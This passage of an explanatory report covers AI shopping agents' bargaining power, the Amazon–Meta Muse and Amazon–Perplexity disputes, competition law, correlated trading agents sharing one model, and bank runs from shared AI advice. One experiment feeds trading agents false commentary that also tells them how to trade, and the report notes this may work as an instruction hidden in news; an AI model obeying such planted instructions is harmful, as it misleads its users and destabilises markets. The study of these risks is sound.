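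A larger provider doesn't automatically get a larger discount per unit. A provider that accounts for only 3 percent of the seller's sales could threaten a loss of $150,000 and get terms worth $75,000, which is again $2.50 a unit. Size helps when a large loss would do the seller disproportionate damage. If the seller has fixed costs of $9 million and a profit of $1 million, losing $1.5 million would leave it with a loss of $500,000, while losing $150,000 would still leave it a profit of $850,000.

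Such threats are still small. The consulting firm Bain, quoted by NDTV Profit, estimates that agents lead 0.4 percent of global transactions and account for 0.2 percent of their value. At 0.4 percent, a seller would sell 4,000 of its million units through all providers' agents combined. If half of those buyers bought from it directly instead, delisting by every provider at once would cost it $20,000. An authority still has to look at individual sellers, because some may depend on agents far more than average.

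### Who keeps the discount

According to Gal and Elkin-Koren, users' share of the gain depends mainly on the provider's market power over them. Suppose negotiated discounts are worth $50 a year to a user, and a rival assistant gets the same discounts and passes them all on. If switching to the rival would cost the user $40 in time and lost purchase history, and the user looks only a year ahead, the provider can keep almost $40 of the $50. If switching cost $5, the provider could keep only about $5.

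Easy switching is therefore the main argument against worrying about providers' power. It would also protect sellers, because users could leave an assistant that refused to buy what they wanted. People take up new assistants quickly. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Meta's Muse agent became the top free app in Apple's US store within about a week of its launch on September 8, 2026.

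Downloads show that people will try a new assistant, but not that they will stop using the old one. Users also have to notice a problem before they switch, and hidden payments and missing offers are hard to spot. Even after switching, they may get similar recommendations if both assistants run on the same model. Gal and Elkin-Koren suggest that a provider could signal its incentives to users by earning a percentage of what it saves them.

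### Retailers that refuse agents

Retailers can also bargain with access to their shops. On September 20, 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after asking Meta to exclude Amazon's site. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship.

Amazon objected that Meta's AI agent, Muse, did not identify itself and could see customers' account pages and order histories. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports Meta's claim that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

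The bargaining formula suggests why Amazon can block Muse. Amazon may lose few sales because Muse users can still open Amazon themselves, while Muse becomes less useful without Amazon. According to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, the block will probably have little effect on Amazon's total sales. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms. Shortly after Cyber Monday, Digiday wrote that Amazon was reportedly considering lifting the block.

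Advertising may be another reason for a shop to refuse agents. Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, including Buy for Me, which buys from other shops. Amazon says Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

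Other companies have taken a range of positions.

| Company | Position on outside agents, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Walmart | Plans to let Muse shop for customers, within limits Walmart set |
| Target | Treats an agent's purchases as authorized by the shopper |
| Sephora | Admits selected agents |
| Gap, Coach | Allow browsing but not buying |
| eBay, Kohl's | Restrict or block some agent activity |
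| United Airlines | Prohibits personal agents from booking flights |
| Best Buy | Makes customers responsible for what their agents do |
| JPMorgan Chase | Restricts outside agents on customers' accounts |

*Compiled from NDTV Profit and Digiday.*

Target changed its terms ahead of a partnership with Google's Gemini. Mistakes by shopping agents are a concern for shops and their customers. In a Visa study of 22 models, shopping agents failed in about 43 percent of test runs. In more than half of those failures, they bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements.

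### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts through its Comet browser, whose assistant can log in and place orders. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law) and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site.

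The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted that ban on August 4. According to the court's description, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that they also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice".

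Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling remained in place on September 10. Amazon then amended its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that something Perplexity told the appeals court was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. On December 1, the trial judge removed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the iPhone and iPad assistant go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

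As of December 2026, Perplexity faces no injunction, but the case continues. The appeals court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the decision was tied to the facts presented. An agent that works differently could get a different result. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit agents. A retailer can still block them by technical means, and may be able to sue for breach of its terms of use.

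### Questions for competition law

US and EU competition law both distinguish agreements between companies from the conduct of one powerful company. Agreements fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the US and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, while the conduct of one powerful company falls under Section 2 and Article 102. Users who independently choose the same assistant have not agreed with each other to demand lower prices. But if competing businesses buy their supplies through one provider, an authority would ask whether they are also coordinating their own sales.

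Market share is only a rough screen. Gal and Elkin-Koren cite a 1996 US policy on health care, withdrawn in 2023, under which agencies presumed joint buying to be beneficial if the group bought less than 35 percent of the product's total sales. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the companies' combined share is at most 15 percent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell.

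These percentages are shares of a whole market, not of one seller's sales. In the example, the provider's agents buy 30 percent of one seller's units but might buy only 5 percent of all similar products.

The main question about a dominant provider is whether it excludes competitors. It might forbid sellers to offer lower prices elsewhere, pressure them not to supply rival agents, or make it hard for users to leave. It could also covertly exclude a seller by choosing criteria that the seller's product can't meet. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect competition to discourage this, because agents that ignore good offers are less useful to users, but the incentive changes if the provider also sells products.

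The EU can set some rules before a court finds any abuse. Its Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants and limits designated companies' use of price-parity clauses and their favoring of their own products in rankings. Whether the rules apply to a particular shopping agent depends on how the European Commission classifies and designates the service.

US law generally lets a company choose its trading partners, with narrow exceptions, while EU law can impose broader duties on dominant companies. If a retailer that runs its own assistant blocks outside shopping agents, an authority would have to decide whether it is protecting its customers or keeping out a competitor. The authority could check whether the retailer admits outside agents that identify themselves and meet the same security standards as its own assistant.

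Paid recommendations are partly a matter of consumer protection. EU law already bans undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results, but an authority may have to decide whether a product chosen by an agent counts as a search result.

### Figures an authority would need

| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Share of each seller's units, and of the whole market, bought by the provider's agents | Shows how much business the provider could withhold |
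| Share of buyers who would come directly after a delisting | Determines how many sales the seller would lose |
| Seller's price and avoidable cost per unit | Shows whether a discount comes out of a high profit margin |
| Units supplied and spending on new products, before and after the deal | Reveals whether sellers are cutting back |
| Discounts to users, and payments from sellers to the provider | Shows who keeps the gain |
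| Users who leave each month, and the time and data they lose by leaving | Tests whether switching is easy |
| Contract terms and ranking rules that affect particular sellers | Reveals exclusion and paid recommendations |

The share of buyers who would come directly is the hardest to measure, because people may not do what they predict in a survey. Amazon's block on Muse offers some evidence. With access to both companies' records, an authority could identify people who shopped on Amazon through Muse before September 20 and count how many of their later purchases they made directly on Amazon. Comparing them with similar customers who never used Muse would help remove the effect of the holiday season.

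The result would probably overstate how many buyers return after an ordinary delisting. Amazon showed Muse users a message about the block, so they knew they had to visit the site themselves. If an agent drops a product and buys a substitute without telling its user, the seller could lose more sales than one would estimate from the Muse records.

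## Testing how traders that share a model move prices

Traders can harm one another by acting alike even if none has any power over the market. In August 2007, a number of hedge funds that picked stocks by computer lost heavily within a few days, although the stock market as a whole moved much less. The funds had similar strategies, so they held many of the same stocks. The usual explanation is that at least one fund had to sell quickly, which lowered the prices of stocks the others also held, and their losses made them sell too.

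Agents that share a model could end up in the same position. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold a block of one company's shares at a price of $100, and each block sold lowers the price by 2 cents. Each agent also has a stop-loss, a price at which it sells automatically to limit its losses. If the stops are spread evenly between $60 and $100, there are 25 for every dollar. A $1 fall then triggers 25 sales, which lower the price by another 50 cents, which triggers about 12 more sales, and so on. In general:

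Total fall = initial fall / (1 − stops per dollar × price effect of one sale)

Here, the product is 25 × 0.02 = 0.5, so the $1 fall becomes $2. If the shared model sets tighter limits, with all the stops between $80 and $100, there are 50 stops per dollar and the product is 1. The selling then continues until every agent has sold, which lowers the price by about $20.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, lists such simultaneous exits among the risks of similar agents but notes a lack of studies on their market impact at scale. Most of the evidence comes from small simulated markets.

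### Sound news and false news

Agreement among traders can also make prices more accurate. Suppose a share's value jumps from $100 to $120, and the traders' orders close a fifth of the gap between price and value in each round. After five rounds, the gap has shrunk from $20 to 20 × 0.8⁵, or about $6.60. If half the traders buy and sell at random instead, the rest close only a tenth of the gap per round, and about $11.80 remains after five rounds. But if all the traders wrongly believe the share is worth $90, the same process takes the price to $90.

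*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested both situations. The experimenters simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset. Its value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. In each market, agents running on a single model traded alongside "noise traders", programs that trade at random. The agents saw the price, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the asset's value.

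With all three models tested, prices followed the asset's value more closely as agents replaced noise traders. In markets with only agents, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini scored lowest of the three on general tests, but it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong, which corrected it faster.

The experimenters then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. At full participation, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100 percent with neutral commentary to 68 percent for the Gemini agents, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

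The commentary also instructed agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test can't show whether they misjudged the evidence or followed an instruction hidden in the news. A builder might prevent the latter by having the program filter what the model reads. Each condition had only three runs. Each market also contained only one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have resisted the false story, and mixing would not help if the story misled every model.

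### How much different models differ

In a separate test, the experimenters gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, which varied in price gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five replies to each situation, removed the part of the response that the price gap explained, and correlated what remained for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests were more strongly correlated (p ≈ 0.001). Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

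Both results are less certain than they look. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the p-value is too low. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out a company effect. The remaining correlation also includes reactions to analysts' views, which may be sensible rather than mistaken.

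The link between capability and market risk is also indirect. Every simulated market consisted of copies of one model, and copies act alike whether the model is strong or weak. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst with the false commentary, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Combining models reduces the variance of the shared deviations from 0.021, for one model, to no lower than 0.010. The paper concludes that adding models from more providers doesn't address the main cause, but judging by its figures, mixing models does seem to help. If all agents run on one model, nearly all of its variance remains, however many agents there are. Splitting them evenly among seven models would reduce the variance to about 0.012 (0.010 + 0.011/7) and make the typical deviation about a quarter smaller.

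*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that the stock-price predictions of eight models vary together. Asking one model to play different investors adds little variety. In Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?*, the combined portfolio of a large group of investor personas shared 92 percent of its stocks with the answer to a single neutral prompt. Using 100 personas gave essentially the same result as using 25.

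### One model or two in the same market

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) compared single-model and mixed-model markets, using 14 models. Each single-model market had 20 agents, and each mixed market had 12 agents on each of two models. The agents traded shares for 20 rounds. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.70 per round, while cash earned 5 percent interest, so a share was worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The prompt told agents all these terms, including the share value.

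Even so, some populations produced large bubbles.

| Model | Typical error, single-model market | Typical error, mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |

*Selected models. Square root of the mean squared pricing error for a share worth 14, calculated from Ouyang and Sui.*

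The error was smaller in mixed markets for six of the 14 models and larger for eight. Mixing mostly moved results toward the middle. Four of the five models with the largest errors did better in mixed markets, while five of the six that had priced the share almost perfectly did worse. The mean squared error across all 14 models fell from 25.4 to 19.8, but GPT-4o mini accounts for about two-thirds of that drop.

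The choice of model mattered more than the number of models. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B come from the same company and are the same size, yet one produced the worst bubbles and the other hardly any. An exchange that required its members to use different models could therefore make bubbles worse if the added models were prone to them. All 14 models are now old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today.

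A prompt that reaches every agent can also create or shrink a bubble. When Ouyang and Sui told all agents to chase price trends, what appears to be the average price rose from 17.0 to 22.3. Telling them to focus on the share's value lowered it to 15.4. A company that runs many trading agents could change all their instructions by editing one system prompt, so it should test each edit on a simulated market before releasing it.

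### Following other traders

An agent can also go wrong by ignoring what it knows and copying the crowd, which economists call herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, tested whether language models do this. They gave language models the same task that 32 finance professionals in London had done in a 2009 experiment. That experiment was based on Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky's model of markets.

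An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal, white (suggesting 100) or blue (suggesting 0), that is correct 70 percent of the time. Eight traders act one at a time, and each sees what the earlier ones did. Before learning its signal, a trader states what it would do for each one. A trader is herding if it makes the same choice for both signals and that choice follows the direction most earlier traders took.

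Whether copying makes sense depends on the price. Suppose the first two traders follow their signals and buy. The chance that the asset is worth 100 is then 84 percent, and a blue signal lowers it to 70 percent. If the price has risen to 84 to reflect the purchases, a trader with a blue signal should sell, because the asset is worth only 70 on average. If the price is still 50, the same trader should ignore the signal and buy.

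Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B or Amazon's Nova Pro, using one model at a time.

| Decision | People, full adjustment | Agents, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Agents, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, whichever it is | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
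| Make the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |

*Prices adjust either fully or slowly to earlier trades. From Hansen and Lee; trades against both signals, which were rare, are left out.*

The agents' identical trades, the 9 percent in the second column, all went against the crowd, usually because the agents ignored what earlier trades revealed. In one market, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a series of sales. An agent reasoned that it should buy because a blue signal still left a 30 percent chance that the asset was worth 100, which gave it an expected value of 30. If the agent had taken the earlier sales into account, its estimate would have been about 7. The same habit cost agents money when prices adjusted slowly, because they never copied others, even though that would have been the better choice in 37 percent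 of their decisions.

Agents did follow the crowd when told that doing so was the best choice. With this prompt and slow price adjustment, they herded in 47 percent of decisions, although herding was optimal in 82 percent. Nova Pro still never herded. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance to raise profits, so the low rate of herding under neutral instructions may not hold in practice.

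Changing the colors so that red meant good news and green meant bad news led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to trade against its signal in every decision, even though the instructions explained the colors. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected, which suggests that newer models may be less prone to this error.

### Acting alike without copying

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake shows how agents can all be wrong together without herding, since each agent relied on its own signal and misread it in the same way. Hansen and Lee set aside the risk of many traders using one model, but they suggest that agents' independence from the crowd might make reactions to news more varied, which depends on whether the agents have different news.

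Suppose an asset is valuable, and 1,000 agents each buy it on a good signal and sell it on a bad one. Signals are correct 70 percent of the time. If each agent has an independent signal, about 700 buy and 300 sell, so net purchases average 400, with a standard deviation of about 29. If all the agents read one report that is correct 70 percent of the time, they all buy or all sell. Net purchases still average 400 over many trials, but in each trial they are either +1,000 or −1,000. No agent copies another in either case, so the low herding rate in Hansen and Lee's experiment is compatible with the large errors in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, where every agent read the same commentary.

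Ouyang and Sui's results seem harder to reconcile, because their agents did follow price trends. After a 10 percent rise in one round, agents expected returns over the next ten rounds to be about 4 to 6 percentage points higher. One likely reason is that these agents had no private signals. Past prices were the main information that changed from round to round, and the prompt asked for price forecasts. Hansen and Lee's agents had a private signal with a stated accuracy, which they could use in a simple calculation. An agent may therefore resist the crowd when it has its own evidence but still follow a trend when it has little besides past prices.

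### Evidence from real markets

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) documents 3,505 agents that all ran on Qwen3-235B and traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. They traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that usually have no underlying business. Users funded the agents and could change their settings and strategy instructions. The agents called the model 7.5 million times in total, or about 100 times a day each.

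In Ouyang and Sui's study, Qwen3-235B priced a share almost perfectly, but that share had a stated value of 14. A memecoin pays no dividend and nobody promises to buy it back, so researchers can't measure how far its price is from its value, but they can measure whether the agents buy and sell at the same time. Simultaneous trading wouldn't show that the shared model was the cause, because all the agents were watching the same 12 prices. To test that, researchers would need to compare them with agents on another model, trading in the same market with similar instructions.

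Outages offer a natural experiment because they remove one model from many investors at once. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) found that when ChatGPT was unavailable, stock trading volume dropped, especially for companies with fresh news, and returns varied less. The researchers attribute this to a loss of informed trading, and they found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. Returns could also vary less during outages if ChatGPT's users normally push prices in the same direction, so the change in variance alone isn't enough to tell whether the shared model helps or harms the market.

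### A test with one or several models and true or false news

A trading firm or an exchange can separate these causes by running four kinds of simulated market, in which the agents use either one model or several and receive either true or false news. The false news should make a claim about the asset without telling agents how to trade. A market of noise traders provides a baseline.

The tester should run a single-model market for every model in the mixture and compare the mixed market with the average of those markets. Comparing it with only one single-model market could make mixing look good or bad depending on which model the tester picked. Agents should also start with different amounts of cash and shares. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, identical starting portfolios made agents reach their limits at similar times, which added correlation unrelated to the model.

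For each market, the tester records the average pricing error, the size of price swings and the share of orders that push the price toward the asset's value.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| False news causes equal errors in single-model and mixed markets | The models all believe the same story | Check news before agents receive it, and use separate sources |
| False news causes larger errors in single-model markets on average | Copies share a weakness that other models lack | Mix models |
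| Errors are large only when one particular model is present | That model's own habits | Replace it |
| Errors are large even with true news | Trend-chasing or badly sized orders | Change the prompt and limit order sizes |

The tester should then repeat the false-news markets but give each agent a separate report, some of them true and some false. If the errors shrink, the common report was synchronizing the agents. Another version should add stop-losses and a sudden forced sale, since a test with only news won't show the kind of selling that hit the funds in 2007.

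As in the road simulations, each complete run counts as one observation. If the pricing error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2, the tester needs about 63 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1. With three runs of each kind, the difference would have to be well above 4 for the same chance of detection. A market with 50 agents and 100 rounds takes 5,000 model calls, so 63 runs of each of the four kinds take about 1.3 million. Testers who can't make that many calls can use fewer agents per market, but should still do the same number of runs.

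## Judging whether shared financial advice could start a bank run

Depositors who all withdraw together can destroy a bank, even one that could have repaid everyone if they had waited, whereas a price that falls when trading agents all sell together can recover later.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends the other $80,000 to borrowers who will repay $88,000 in a year. The bank promises $1,050 to each depositor who waits a year, but anyone can withdraw their $1,000 before then. If everyone waits, the bank will have $108,000 and owe $105,000, so it is sound.

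If more than 20 people withdraw, the bank has to sell loans early, for perhaps 85 percent of what it lent. If everyone wants to withdraw, it can raise only $88,000, so 88 people get their money and 12 get nothing. A depositor who stays while 47 others leave gets about $1,001 at the end of the year. If 48 others leave, a depositor who stays gets about $995, less than the $1,000 they would have received by leaving.

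Each depositor should therefore stay if the others stay, and withdraw if the others withdraw. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that both outcomes can be stable for the same bank, but their model doesn't predict which will occur. One explanation is that a "sunspot" triggers the run. A sunspot is an event that everyone sees and expects others to react to, even if it has nothing to do with the bank. Rajan and Ruaño object in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) that supervisors can't measure a sunspot or test a bank against it.

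### How private information decides the outcome

Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner offered a solution in 2005, using a method called global games. In their model, each depositor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the bank's strength. Depositors with very low estimates withdraw no matter what the others do. A depositor with a slightly higher estimate knows that many others probably have very low estimates and will withdraw, so that depositor withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to the next higher estimate, and so on. A similar chain starts with the depositors who have very high estimates and always stay. The two chains meet at a single cutoff. Depositors with estimates below it withdraw, and those with estimates above it stay.

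Suppose the bank's true strength is 3 points above the cutoff, and depositors' estimates are spread evenly up to 5 points on either side of the true value. Then 20 percent of depositors have an estimate below the cutoff and withdraw their money. If the bank weakens by a point, 30 percent withdraw. Withdrawals rise gradually because depositors have different information.

If all depositors get their estimate from one assistant, these differences disappear, and either everyone withdraws or nobody does. When the bank is 3 points above the cutoff, there is a 20 percent chance that the assistant's estimate falls below the cutoff and everyone withdraws.

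The single cutoff may disappear too, because it depends on depositors being unsure what the others know. If they know that everyone has the same estimate, everyone staying and everyone withdrawing can again both be stable outcomes. Unlike a forecast that a bar will be crowded, which can prove wrong because it keeps people away, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail.

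### An example with one assistant

Suppose a bank has 100,000 depositors with equal balances and can pay out 20 percent of its deposits at once. Thirty percent of the depositors follow one assistant's advice. If the assistant has an independent 10 percent chance of advising each follower to withdraw all their money, about 3,000 people do so, with a standard deviation of 52. That is 3 percent of deposits, which the bank can easily pay.

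If all followers get the same advice, and that advice is "leave" one time in ten, they still withdraw 3 percent of deposits on average. But when the advice is "leave", they withdraw 30 percent at once, and the bank fails.

In general, a bank can't meet the withdrawals if:

assistant's share of deposits × share of followers told to leave × share who obey > share the bank can pay at once

In the example, more than two-thirds of the followers have to obey for their withdrawals to break the bank by themselves. If only half do, they withdraw 15 percent of deposits and the bank survives, unless other depositors notice and become worried. Total withdrawals reach 20 percent once those depositors take out about 6 percent of the remaining deposits.

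### AI investors in a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, tested how AI investors behave in a similar situation. A mutual fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 decide whether to redeem their share now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays:

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the fund's strength, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who redeem. The 1.25 means that the fund, selling in a hurry, has to sell $1.25 of investments to pay out $1. At a strength of 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody redeems but less than 1 if 14 or more do. In theory, everyone should redeem if the fund's strength is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.76. In between, everyone redeeming and everyone staying are both stable outcomes.

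The experimenters used two kinds of investor. The language-model investors were separate calls to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, at a temperature of zero. The others used Q-learning, in which a program tries each action many times and keeps a running estimate of how much that action earns.

| What investors face | Q-learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength known to all | All redeem below about 0.56, all stay above it | Agree at the extremes, split in the middle range |
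| Same, but the fund may default and pay nothing | Redeem even from strong funds, up to about 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Private, slightly inaccurate estimates of strength | Close to theory if estimates are precise, otherwise too many redeem | Close to theory |

*Results for 30 active investors, from Anand and colleagues.*

Default risk affected the Q-learning investors so strongly because a short run of defaults can switch them to redeeming. After each attempt, the program's new estimate of what an action is worth is 90 percent of the old estimate plus 10 percent of the latest payoff. Suppose the fund's strength is 0.8, so that it defaults 20 percent of the time and staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Five defaults in a row reduce the estimate for staying from 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The program then mostly redeems, so it rarely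 gets the payoffs from staying that would correct its estimate. Agents built on language models don't normally learn this way, but other software that moves money might.

The language-model investors split in the middle range despite identical prompts. Anand and colleagues attribute this to tiny numerical differences between calls, which led some investors to expect that everyone would stay and others to prepare for the worst. Copies of a model can therefore disagree when a decision is close. That disagreement may prevent a complete run, but it makes withdrawals harder to predict.

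When the investors had private estimates, they all reasoned that the others would follow a cutoff. In one round at a strength of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues conclude that language models are less prone to runs than Q-learning. This holds only if the models' information is accurate. All 30 language-model investors redeemed when told the fund's strength was below 0.5, which was the correct decision because the information was true. If one assistant wrongly told them that a fund at 0.8 had a strength of 0.45, all 30 would probably redeem too, much as false commentary misled whole markets of trading agents. The experiment didn't include a false report and used only one language model.

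Investors' decisions also depended on wording. Fewer chose the equivalent of redeeming when the experimenters removed every reference to a fund and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B".

### Simulated banks

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank run over several rounds, so agents could react to earlier withdrawals. In each simulation, 15 depositor agents using the same model decided up to 12 times whether to withdraw. They saw how much cash the bank had at the end of the previous round and how much depositors had withdrawn. Those who kept their money in the bank until the end would earn 11.4 percent if the bank survived.

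The bank failed in 27 of 35 trials, or 77 percent. By the paper's figures, depositors had to withdraw about 57 percent of deposits before the bank became insolvent, so the failures involved large bank runs. In another version, Fu and colleagues gave the bank more cash and better investments, but it still failed in 17 of 20 trials.

| Model | Bank survived, no agreements | Bank survived, depositors could form a coalition |
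|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

*From Fu and colleagues.*

The way agents reported their decisions may have contributed to the failures. Each agent stated a probability of withdrawing, and the program then used a random draw to decide whether it withdrew. An agent that reports a probability of only 7 percent in all 12 rounds has a 58 percent chance of leaving at some point, so mild caution could drain the bank without any panic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average probability rose toward 53 percent as the runs went on. The prompt also reminded agents that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk.

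These runs show large differences between models, so a supervisor would want to know which model depositors' agents use, as well as how many agents use it. The runs don't show that sharing a model caused the failures, because none of them mixed models or included people.

Rajan and Ruaño used GPT-4.1 mini to simulate depositors who could read each other's posts. In a scenario based on Silicon Valley Bank, 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5 percent of insured ones. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives an overall withdrawal rate of 30 percent for the bank, and the overall rate can't be lower than both groups' rates if they all come from the same simulation. The difference between the groups is plausible, but even insured depositors often withdrew.

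### How many people ask, and whether they get the same answer

World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利 經濟學家：恐引爆銀行擠兌潮* reports that about 40 percent of the 4,000 US adults surveyed by the research firm J.D. Power in July 2026 said they had asked AI for personal finance advice. Arab48 reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that about a fifth of UK adults, or 11 million people, are likely to use AI that can act on its own within goals they set.

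People who ask an AI for financial advice won't necessarily move all their money. Suppose 40 percent of a bank's customers ask AI about their finances, half of them use the same assistant, and it tells them all to withdraw their money. If one in ten does, the bank loses only 2 percent of its deposits. Chatbot advice alone is therefore unlikely to bring down a bank that can pay out 20 percent. The risk is greater if agents have permission to move money, because users then don't have to do anything.

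The surveys don't show how similar the advice is, and other evidence is indirect. Asking one model to play many investors added little variety to its stock picks, but picking stocks differs from judging whether a bank is safe. The investors in Ex Machina split when the decision was close and agreed when it was clear.

A bank or supervisor could estimate the action correlation r directly by using 30 realistic news stories about a bank, some of them false, as test situations. In the example, r is 0 when followers get independent advice and 1 when they all get the same advice. The tester should compute r separately for insured and uninsured customers, because good advice differs between the two groups.

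The test should include false stories because they are cheap to produce. In *Our reliance on AI-generated news could lead to more bank runs*, Tarantola describes a UK study's warning that AI-written stories could start a run by claiming that customers' money isn't safe. An executive at Revolut, an online bank, thought such a run was unlikely but possible.

### Speed in March 2023

On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew more than $40 billion, about 24 percent of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank the next day. According to Rajan and Ruaño, it had $173.1 billion in deposits, about 94 percent of them uninsured, and $13 billion in liquid assets, enough to cover 7.5 percent of deposits.

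The speed of withdrawals matters because a bank needs time to raise cash. The bank with 100 depositors can pay only 20 of them if it has no time to sell loans, but 88 if it does. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) similarly explains that slow withdrawals let a bank find other funding or sell assets, while fast ones can cause it to fail before it can do either.

The run also spread quickly. A presentation published by the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, identifies 22 banks that suffered runs between March 9 and March 13. Large uninsured depositors drove these runs, which the presentation calls "not a retail phenomenon".

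The number of people who use an assistant is therefore a poor measure of the danger. If 30 percent of customers follow one assistant but hold only 5 percent of deposits, they can't cause a 20 percent outflow on their own. Agents that manage companies' cash could, because each controls far more money. Fintech Takes quotes a scenario in which many uninsured depositors tell their agents to minimize the risk of loss. The agents all read the same press release from the bank and decide to withdraw the deposits. Each decision makes sense for the agent's own user, but together the withdrawals amount to a bank run.

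### Panic and the search for better rates

Agents may also move money when nobody is worried about a bank, as Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, described in a September 2026 essay. According to BTC-Echo's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*, US checking accounts pay 0.1 percent on average, while newer competitors pay 3 to 5 percent. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with $300 to $500. Most people leave their money where it is because moving it takes effort, but an agent can move it for them.

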